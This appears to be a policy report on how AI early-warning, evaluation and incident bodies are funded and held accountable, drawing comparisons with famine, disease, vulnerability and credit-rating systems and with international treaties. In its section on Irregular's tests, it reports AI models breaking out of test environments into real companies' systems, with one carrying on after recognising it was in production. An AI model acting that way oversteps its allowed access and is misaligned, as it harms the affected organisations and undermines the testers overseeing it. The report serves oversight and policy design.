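### What Britain and America spend

The two best-known government testing bodies have very different budgets. DSIT (2025), the British science department that contains the AI Security Institute, gave it £66 million in 2025/26 and plans £60 million for each of the next four years. The American centre, CAISI, has received $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (The Trump administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older name is used here.)

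| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Core budget, 2026 | £60 million | $10 million |
| Extra money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | a $10 million loan, spread over two years |
| Plans | £60 million a year to 2029/30, before the extra money | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Staff | more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | less than a third of AISI's |

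The technical headcount comes from DSIT's annual report (2026). The staff comparison and the loan come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts it at about eight times. Both ratios are reasonable. At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is eight times $10 million, while £66 million is nearly six times the $15 million CAISI has this year if half the loan is counted.

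A four-year plan lets AISI offer jobs that will last beyond the next budget. But DSIT says its figures are a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that performs poorly. The plan is also flat, so if prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for the final year will buy about 6% less than the £60 million for the first. The additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) should more than make up for that. If the institute spent it evenly over the four years, its annual budget would rise by half.

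The same British budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit's work will be very similar to that of an early-warning body. Ministers will find it easier to see the value of handling an incident than of preventing one, so any forecasting the unit does would be safer with a separate budget.

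CAISI's prospects depend on Congress. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11 million and describes the request for $28 million. The same request would cut the budget of its parent, NIST, by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress add. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year and a basis in law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that amount. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money and told him that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry.

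### What METR and its neighbours live on

METR, the non-profit that examined OpenAI's agents, has the most detailed rules on funding. It takes no money from AI companies. In 2024 it received about $17 million of a $38 million philanthropic package, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). It lists foundations, pooled funds and individuals among its other donors.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, earlier wrote that it was open to gifts from individual staff at AI laboratories, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, anyone employed by a frontier AI company. This costs METR money, because those employees are among the people who care most about its work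 and can best afford to support it.

AI companies can still create difficulties for METR even though they don't pay it. They give it free access to models and large amounts of free compute, measured in tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both. Barnes points out that METR also competes with developers for staff, because the people able to judge their safety arguments could also work for them.

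Two of METR's public funders create conflicts of interest. AISI donates to METR, which is due to review AISI's July incident. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office, which is questioning OpenAI while METR's researchers work inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either payment has changed a finding. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove, so the AISI review should state how much AISI has given.

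The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, is a much smaller non-profit that depends on grants, volunteers and donated services. One person has compiled half of the database's reports, so losing the funding for a single job could cause a sudden drop in reports that looks like a drop in AI incidents. Sentinel also relies on donors, and its founders published a funding memo to find them. It occasionally takes on work on specific risks, and should publish who requested and paid for it.

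The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite approach and is funded by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such a forum may well hear things that developers would never tell METR. But the public can't see what the members share with each other, and a member that objects to a public warning can threaten to leave and stop paying its fee.

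### Three services that nearly stopped

#### FEWS NET

The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, in 1985, after famine in Ethiopia. The US foreign-aid agency, USAID, paid for the network, and a contractor, Chemonics, ran much of it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid. A week later Chemonics received an order to stop work, and by the end of the month the network's website was offline.

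The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) stopped publishing forecasts because the US aid freeze covered nearly everything USAID paid for, not because anyone had judged the forecasts to be poor. It was publishing again by the middle of 2025, and the State Department took over when USAID closed that July, so the network still depends on one government. The interruption also affects later forecasts, because analysts compare each season's prices and harvests with earlier ones and now have a gap in the record.

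A similar funding gap would be just as damaging in AI. An AI body that lost its funding for five months from late May 2026 would have missed the agents' message board, the attack on Hugging Face and the announcement about Medicare.

#### ProMED

Many people use ProMED, which posted an early notice about the outbreak in Wuhan in 2019, but few pay for it. The International Society for Infectious Diseases, a non-profit, runs the service. In July 2023 the society said that ProMED was short of money and that other organisations were copying its data and selling it. The society planned to charge for subscriptions and restrict access to the archive.

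Twenty-one of ProMED's moderators, the specialists who check and post reports, suspended their work in August. They complained about late payment of their small stipends and a lack of consultation. The society was still running ProMED in 2025.

A free safety alert reaches the clinics that most need it, but gives nobody a reason to pay. Charging can also discourage the volunteers who supply reports, since they may not want to donate their time to a product that others have to buy. A body that warns of AI incidents could keep its warnings free and charge large companies for extras such as a data feed, as long as it never warns paying customers of a danger before everyone else.

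#### CVE

The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that security teams can tell when they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs it with money from the cybersecurity agency CISA. In a leaked letter dated 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months before it lapsed.

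Some of the programme's board members then announced a foundation to make the catalogue less dependent on one government, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database in May. CISA reportedly assured the board that it would not face another last-minute scare when the extension ended in March 2026. But CISA, which funds the programme, has lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by $707 million, according to MeriTalk.

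#### How long savings last

Suppose a warning body costs $500,000 a month and has $1.8 million in reserve.

| Main funder's share | Monthly shortfall if it stops | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | under 4 months |
| 60% | $300,000 | 6 months |
| 20% | $100,000 | 18 months |

With the reserve in the top row, FEWS NET would probably have run out of money before its funding came back. Five funders at 20% each are much safer, provided they make their decisions independently. Foundations that take advice from the same person may all withdraw at about the same time.

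### When the rated company pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and are paid mainly by those borrowers. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged borrowers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match. The increase was among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

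Who pays an agency may also affect its speed, which matters more for warning. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which is paid by bond issuers, with a smaller agency that charges its subscribers, and found that the smaller agency was quicker to downgrade bonds that later defaulted. Moody's may have been slower partly by choice, because some investors want ratings that don't change every month.

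The best-known failure was in rating mortgage securities. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The agencies' models and the fall in house prices contributed heavily to those downgrades, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of fees.

More competition between rating agencies, one of several remedies that governments and researchers have considered, seems to have made ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older ones gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. A borrower with three agencies to choose from can more easily avoid the strictest.

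In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their initial review of mortgage securities even if the borrower then hired another agency. In 2013 the EU required borrowers to change agencies periodically, but only for a narrow class of securities. The US Congress asked regulators to study a system in which a board would assign the agency, but the regulators never adopted it. Penalties came late, with Standard & Poor's settling with American authorities for about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's for $864 million in 2017.

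The remedy with the most encouraging results was competition from a rating agency paid by investors rather than by the companies it rates. Han Xia reported in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative about a company after such an agency began to rate it too.

Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that moved randomly selected factories to a new system. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other people rechecked some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that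 7% of plants broke the limit for one pollutant, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the pool or the rechecks. It also concerned smokestack emissions, which anyone with the right instrument can measure again. Still, it is the best evidence available on how to pay AI evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an administrator could assign evaluators to models at random. An evaluator that reported unfavourable results would then not have to worry about losing its next contract.

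### Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests AI models' hacking ability for developers. In 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had got out of a test environment supplied by Irregular and into a real organisation's systems. The environment should have been closed, and the prompt had told the model that it was. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, although the earliest dated from April. On 4 August, OpenAI reported the same kind of breakout in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models.

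Google and Meta have each disclosed that a model escaped from a test environment. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Irregular was the evaluator in multiple cases across the industry. Google's model entered three companies' systems, and the public learned of it nearly two months later, after a newspaper had asked for comment.

An evaluator that reports a client's incident to outsiders may lose the client. No published evidence shows that Irregular held anything back for this reason, or that any developer asked it to. The delays in the Anthropic incidents arose because nobody noticed the incidents until Anthropic went looking, even though the clues were in the records. One model had recognised that it was in real production systems and carried on. Another remarked that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself that it was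 still in a simulation.

The explanation doesn't fully account for Google, which evidently knew before the newspaper published its story. But a company may wait for many reasons, such as finishing an investigation, warning the victims first, taking legal advice, or avoiding bad publicity. Telling these reasons apart would require knowing when Irregular discovered the problem, when it told Google, when the three companies heard, and what the contract allowed Irregular to disclose.

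AISI, which has no clients, publicly disclosed its own incident within a week of discovering it. This is some evidence, though weak, that having clients slows disclosure. AISI ran the test itself, so it had no customer to consult, and its security team noticed the activity within days. A commercial evaluator that watched its tests as closely might have been just as quick.

The arrangement still has an obvious weakness, whatever anyone's motives were. Irregular, which had supplied the faulty environment, told its customer OpenAI that the environment was now safe, and OpenAI cited Irregular when it assured the public that the problems were fixed. Neither company worked for the victims or the public, who were not party to the contract.

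One remedy would be a clause in every testing contract requiring the evaluator to warn a likely victim within hours and notify an early-warning body the same day. The clause would have to apply to all evaluators, because if only the most careful ones insisted on it, a developer could hire someone else, much as borrowers can avoid a strict rating agency.

### Blame and embarrassment in public bodies

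The director of a public body has no clients to lose but does have a job and a budget to protect. Suppose a false alarm does the director harm *a*, through criticism and lost goodwill, and a missed attack does harm *b*. If the chance of an attack is *q*, the director's expected harm is *qb* from keeping quiet and (1 − *q*)*a* from warning. A director who thought only about the job would therefore warn when *q* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

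| A missed attack is as bad for the director as | The director warns above |
|---|---|
| 99 false alarms | 1% |
| 49 false alarms | 2% |
| 9 false alarms | 10% |
| 1 false alarm | 50% |

The banks in the earlier example want a warning when the chance of an attack reaches 2%. A director who expects a public inquiry after every missed attack may warn them at 1%, when disconnecting costs the banks more than it saves. A director whose minister hates false alarms may wait until 10%. Secrecy also discourages warnings. If only one missed attack in five becomes public, a miss that would have been as bad for the director as 49 false alarms is on average only about as bad as ten, so the director's threshold rises from 2% to about 9%.

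A director can suffer from both kinds of blame. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu. David Sencer, who ran the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country and argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. More than 40 million people had the vaccine. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer in 1977. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg faulted the decision mainly for committing the government to the whole programme at the start, with no planned point for reconsidering it.

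When a warning embarrasses a funder, the pressure is usually to suppress it. In December 2024, FEWS NET, which USAID funded, warned of famine in northern Gaza. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, publicly called the report irresponsible and said it used outdated population figures. USAID asked the network to withdraw the report, and it did. Lew may have been right about the figures, since people had been fleeing the area. But USAID was part of a government that was arming Israel, so the withdrawal would have looked political even if every objection was sound. An outside reviewer could have checked the figures while the warning stayed up with a note about the dispute.

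CAISI's recent history is harder to interpret. Transformer reports that the White House removed the centre's new director four days into the job in April 2026, and that the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work.) In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that three senior officials would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Associated Press later described a similar informal arrangement, when the centre still had no permanent head.

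Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. A White House official said the staff were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. None of this proves that anybody suppressed a warning, but without published assessments, outsiders can't tell whether the centre has found nothing alarming or isn't allowed to report what it has found.

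The White House's summary of its proposed cut to CISA's budget accused the agency of focusing more on censorship than on protecting critical systems. Whether or not the accusation is fair, staff at any American warning body will have noticed that an administration can cite an agency's past statements as a reason to shrink it.

Funding that lasts beyond the next election reduces both pressures, as does judging a director on whether the decision was sensible given the forecast rather than on whether an attack happened. For an AI body, the best main source of funding looks like a levy at a rate fixed by law, paid into a fund that neither ministers nor developers control. Legislating for the levy would take years, so a new body will probably have to start with a multi-year grant and a reserve.

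### The proposed AI-ISAC, and how the types compare

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a group through which organisations in one industry tell each other about threats. American banks set one up in 1999 and fund it through membership fees. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the national cyber director. It would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

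*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the AI industry also have representatives in the centre. The AI-ISAC would then include government, developers and potential victims. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness, and notes that they lack commercial reasons to manage risks to the whole country. It therefore wants the government to prepare a plan for mandatory sharing in case voluntary sharing fails.

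Including developers would probably give the centre earlier news. But a company whose agent had escaped would then take part alongside the organisations the agent might attack, and would have a say in how the centre described the danger. Developers should supply evidence but have no vote on warnings about their own models.

Public money should pay for the AI-ISAC's warnings, which everyone would receive, and members' fees should pay for anything extra. CISA used to pay for much of a similar centre that gave free services to thousands of state and local governments. It ended its support in September 2025, and the centre moved to paid membership, which a large state can afford more easily than a small town. If the AI-ISAC charged for its warnings, a small hospital that could not afford to join would again be the last to hear.

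| Kind of body | Funding | Main incentive | Typical failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (AISI, CAISI) | annual or multi-year public budget | avoid blame for missed attacks, and avoid embarrassing ministers | warns too often after a miss, or goes quiet when a warning is awkward | money that outlasts an election; a legal right to publish |
| Company-run (Frontier Model Forum) | members' fees | keep every member paying | members learn of a danger and outsiders don't | a duty to tell likely victims; outside directors |
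| Non-profit (METR, Sentinel) | donations and grants, sometimes free computing | keep donors interested and keep access to models | overstates the danger, or shrinks when one donor leaves | a limit on each donor's share; published conflicts; outside scoring |
| Commercial (Irregular) | clients' fees | win the next contract | outsiders hear late, or only through the client | a common fund; random assignment; a duty to notify victims |
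| Mixed (AI-ISAC, proposed) | probably public money and members' fees | satisfy government and companies at once | agrees on weak warnings, or loses one payer and drops those who can't pay | free warnings from public money; no vote on one's own incidents |

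## How a warning leads to action, at home and abroad

A warning helps only if it reaches people who can act on it and know that acting on it is their job. The alert of 27 June reached OpenAI's on-call staff and went no further, and more money would not have changed that.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposed an American system with three roles. *Finders* discover that a model can do something dangerous. They may be developers' staff, government testers, hired testers or independent researchers. A *coordinator* collects their reports, judges how urgent each one is and sends it to the right people. *Defenders*, such as government agencies and AI companies, then reduce the danger or use the new ability for defence.

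The system covers what a model can do, so its reports should arrive before an incident. In 2024, someone who discovered a dangerous capability had no obvious place to report it. A researcher might publish the discovery online, while a company might keep quiet for fear of leaking trade secrets or being held liable.

In the invented case below, a developer plans to release a model on 1 May. A hired tester discovers that the model can find serious flaws in software that many hospitals use.

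| Date | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | tester (finder) | sends the coordinator the test record and the release date |
| 3 March | coordinator | checks for earlier reports, rates this one urgent and sends it to the cyber defenders |
| 6 March | cyber defenders | repeat the test and get the same result |
| 9 March | cyber defenders | tell the software's maker about the flaws, and ask other developers to test their own models |
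| 20 March | developer | agrees to delay the release |
| 10 April | software's maker | issues a fix |
| 8 May | coordinator | confirms that nearly all the hospitals have installed the fix, and closes the case |

The remedy takes 67 days, but the release is planned for 60 days after the report. The remedy works only because the developer agrees to delay the release, and nobody in the proposed system could force it to.

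The coordinator would be an office of 15 people in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It would cost $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. This budget would cover sorting reports, but the agencies leading each group of defenders would need their own money. A threat that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

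The bureau was a natural choice in 2024 because an executive order already made developers report some test results to it. President Trump has since revoked that order. According to Mehta, the bureau now has no authority to demand reports of AI incidents.

### Safeguards that tighten as risk rises

Mehta extends the three-role design to models that developers use internally. Defenders would work in four groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would write its plans in advance, including when to isolate a network, withdraw a model's access or call in the National Security Council. The coordinator would also check whether the same trick had worked against two companies' models, which neither company could easily discover alone.

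The second half of the system sets safeguards according to three measures. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the amount of computation used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* is the number of hours testers have spent trying to make the model misbehave, where hours count for less if the testers lack independence or full access. The *Alignment Robustness Score*, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model keeps to its safety rules under pressure.

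Mehta works through an invented Model X.

| Measure | Model X | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ | top tier |
| Weighted testing hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | at least 1,000 | too little testing |
| Robustness | 0.62 | at least 0.75 | too inconsistent |

The developer would have to restrict Model X's network access, give it no new users or tools, and stop it from changing code that other systems depend on until outsiders had audited it. Model X would also need more testing, as it is 412 weighted hours short. An independent institute could make that up in 412 hours with full access but would need 1,030 hours with only an enhanced version of customers' access, so the developer has a good reason to grant full access.

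The system also penalises secrecy, because the score uses the top of the plausible range for autonomy (0.55 to 0.85) and for reach (0.10 to 0.25). The middle estimates, 0.70 and 0.15, would give 3.15 × 10²⁵ and keep Model X out of the top tier. Mehta attributes the higher score to partial disclosure, but the only gap the example mentions is the developer's incomplete account of the model's tools, which affects autonomy. Even if a full account settled autonomy at 0.70, the score would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, still in the top tier. To leave that tier, the developer would have to narrow the range for reach instead. A coordinator using this formula should tell companies which missing fact most affects their score.

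Mehta calls the limits and the weights for access illustrative. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes exercises to measure how quickly the coordinator sorts reports and check whether defenders apply the remedies. The formula measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so Model X's score would fall if a competitor built a more autonomous agent, even if Model X had not changed.

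Mehta also worries about the coordinator itself, because a government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those it disliked. The suggested protections include legal limits on how officials use the reports and a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

### Should the body that warns also respond?

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international body that would monitor loss of control over AI and leave incident response to others. They think a body that did both jobs might do neither well. Monitoring means watching for gradual changes and treating small incidents as clues, whereas response starts once an incident is confirmed. In a combined body, an emergency would probably take people away from monitoring just when a second incident was most likely to go unnoticed. A body that had ordered an expensive shutdown would also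 have a motive to keep its next forecast high.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes instead that the agency that receives a developer's report within 24 hours also coordinate emergency containment. The agency could later require other developers to make the same repairs. This avoids a handover, where a warning can easily get lost. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, but the 9/11 Commission found that the headquarters managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks. Kraprayoon and colleagues also count unclear responsibility for responding among the main gaps in the American system.

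Nobody has compared the two designs on the same incidents. But someone needed to be responsible for acting on the Phoenix memo, and it didn't have to be the person who wrote it. It makes sense to keep warning and responding separate and agree beforehand who will respond to each kind of warning. The early-warning body should phone that person, record who took the call, and keep the case open until it receives an answer.

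### Three ways to oblige an answer

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for dangers to the EU's financial system but cannot give orders, so it relies on an "act or explain" rule. A government or regulator that receives a recommendation from the board must report what it has done or justify doing nothing, and the board then grades the answer.

The "act or explain" rule covers the board's recommendations but not its warnings. In November 2016 the board warned eight countries about their housing markets. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them because it judged that they had not done enough. This suggests that the warnings alone had a limited effect, although some of the countries had taken steps and the risks had grown. The episode gives little evidence on whether "act or explain" works better. An AI body should attach the duty to its warnings, since an AI agent can do damage long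 before anyone writes a recommendation. It should also publish the replies, or recipients may send the same standard letter every time.

Humanitarian agencies have gone further by releasing money automatically when a forecast crosses a set level. In July 2020, a flood forecast for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh released about $5 million from a UN emergency fund. The World Food Programme used part of it to send about $53 to each of about 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) that families who received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood and were eating better three months later. The study compared them with families who received no transfer, so it can't show how much more early money helps than the same amount sent after a flood.

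An automatic trigger can also fail when people need it. Malawi had insurance that was supposed to pay out when a computer model detected a drought. In 2016 the government declared an emergency affecting millions of people, but the model estimated that very few were affected and did not trigger a payment. The model was set up for a different variety of maize from the one farmers were growing. The insurer eventually paid about $8 million, months late.

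For AI, a fund might pay hospitals' technical staff to work extra hours whenever the forecast chance of an attack in the next month rose above 10%. If the forecasts were calibrated and only just above that level, about nine in ten payments would be followed by a month without an attack. The money should therefore go to work that is useful even if no attack comes, such as installing overdue software updates. Someone should also be able to release the money manually, in case the forecasters have made a mistake like the maize one.

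The third way is a regular meeting. In an August 2026 column for the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of AI companies' technical leaders and the government's top security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official, who could order tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would need no new law. She built a similar partnership at CISA and says it lacked "cadence and consequence".

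The evidence that frequent meetings of senior officials help is anecdotal. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, credited such meetings in December 1999 with making agencies search harder for planned attacks. Condoleezza Rice, the next president's national security adviser, replied that an alert customs officer had caught the man who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport.

A weekly council could have met about six times between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or its significance, so the company's representative might have had nothing to report. Each company would need to search its logs before every meeting. Because the assessment would be secret, the official who received it would also have to decide what to tell potential victims.

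### When one country should warn another

Countries need to agree on which incidents they should contact each other about. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed a test with eight criteria and compared it with the EU's and California's rules as they stood in April 2026. The test sorts incidents into three groups: *escalate* (countries need to coordinate), *alert* (they should share information) and *discard* (no international response).

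| Criterion | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | if not, discard |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | if so, discard |
| 3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? | if so, escalate at once, even without proof of harm |
| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | if so, assess them together |
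| 5. What was the harm, and was it severe (4 or 5 on a five-point scale)? | severe harm that crosses borders means escalate |
| 6. Does containing it require other countries? | if so, at least alert |
| 7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | strengthens the case to escalate |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that others may share? | if so, alert |

The researchers tried the test on ten incidents, escalating five, putting two on alert and discarding three. The test worked best on sudden, serious events such as a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. One of the alerts concerned an AI agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

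Harm that builds up gradually was harder to classify. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The total would justify contacting another government at all times, although no single conversation would. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud. They report that the combined severity of this case triggered escalation, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it reached only level 3 in each category of harm. The outcome therefore seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

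The trial used only ten incidents, chosen by the researchers who had designed the test. They did not run the test on hundreds of ordinary incidents, so the trial can't show how many false alarms the test would produce.

A good test also needs someone who knows the facts. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that the developer who sees a danger first may never see the harm it causes. The Medicare breach would probably have qualified for escalation under the third criterion, as a loss of control. But OpenAI did not find the breach until August, so it could not have told Australia in June.

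### What two treaties have achieved

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention for notifying each other of nuclear accidents. The International Health Regulations of 2005 likewise followed the SARS outbreak, which China had been slow to report.

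| | Nuclear notification convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for safety in another country | any case of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS; for other events, a "yes" to two of four questions about severity, unusualness, spread, and travel or trade |
| Deadline | "forthwith" | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify WHO |
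| If a country says nothing | affected countries have little to go on except their own instruments | WHO can use unofficial reports and ask the country to reply within 24 hours |
| Penalty | none | none |

Compliance with the nuclear convention is hard to judge because serious accidents are rare. In autumn 2017 instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals in a 2019 paper, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has admitted to an accident. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm health, so the convention may not have required anyone to report the release. An AI treaty with a similarly vague trigger for reporting would let a government argue that it had no duty to report an incident.

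The health rules have a longer record. Emily Chan and colleagues found in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010) that the typical delay between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2009. The regulations can't account for all of the improvement, because they took effect in 2007 and the internet spread during the same years. Governments also miss the deadlines. For example, WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and got its answer on 3 January.

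Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a government reported an escaped AI agent, other countries might similarly ban its companies' models. An AI agreement should therefore copy the health rules' fixed deadlines and their use of unofficial reports. Its members should also promise not to punish a country for reporting promptly.

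### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due by November. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. It would let either side warn the other promptly about a serious incident.

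In early December 2026 the channel still had no published rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in November, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Neither government appears to have announced that the November round of AI talks took place or that anyone has used the channel.

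Experts disagree about what should prompt a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a call when an AI agent gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's.

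Triolo adds that both governments first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, since neither can pass on a warning it never received. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. An alert could leave out how the model works and give the time of the incident, the systems at risk, the steps that would block the agent, and a phone number. The government receiving the alert also has to respond. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Technical staff who speak every week about minor incidents would be more likely to answer during a major one.

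### The proposed international registry

In October, scientists from 34 countries called for an international regulator with a registry of incidents. They also want developers to keep advanced models off outside networks at first. Their letter, quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, called some of the breakouts "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has a similar view of them.

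No government appears to have offered to host or pay for the registry since then. CNA reported that EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen had said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so early American support for an international regulator is unlikely.

A registry could start without the power to regulate. Mehta suggests that common standards among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would already make a big difference. Even without the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia could use the same form and record incidents that victims report as well as those that developers admit to. The form should include the dates when the incident happened, when it was discovered and when the victim heard about it. For the Medicare breach, those dates would have shown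 other governments where the delays arose.
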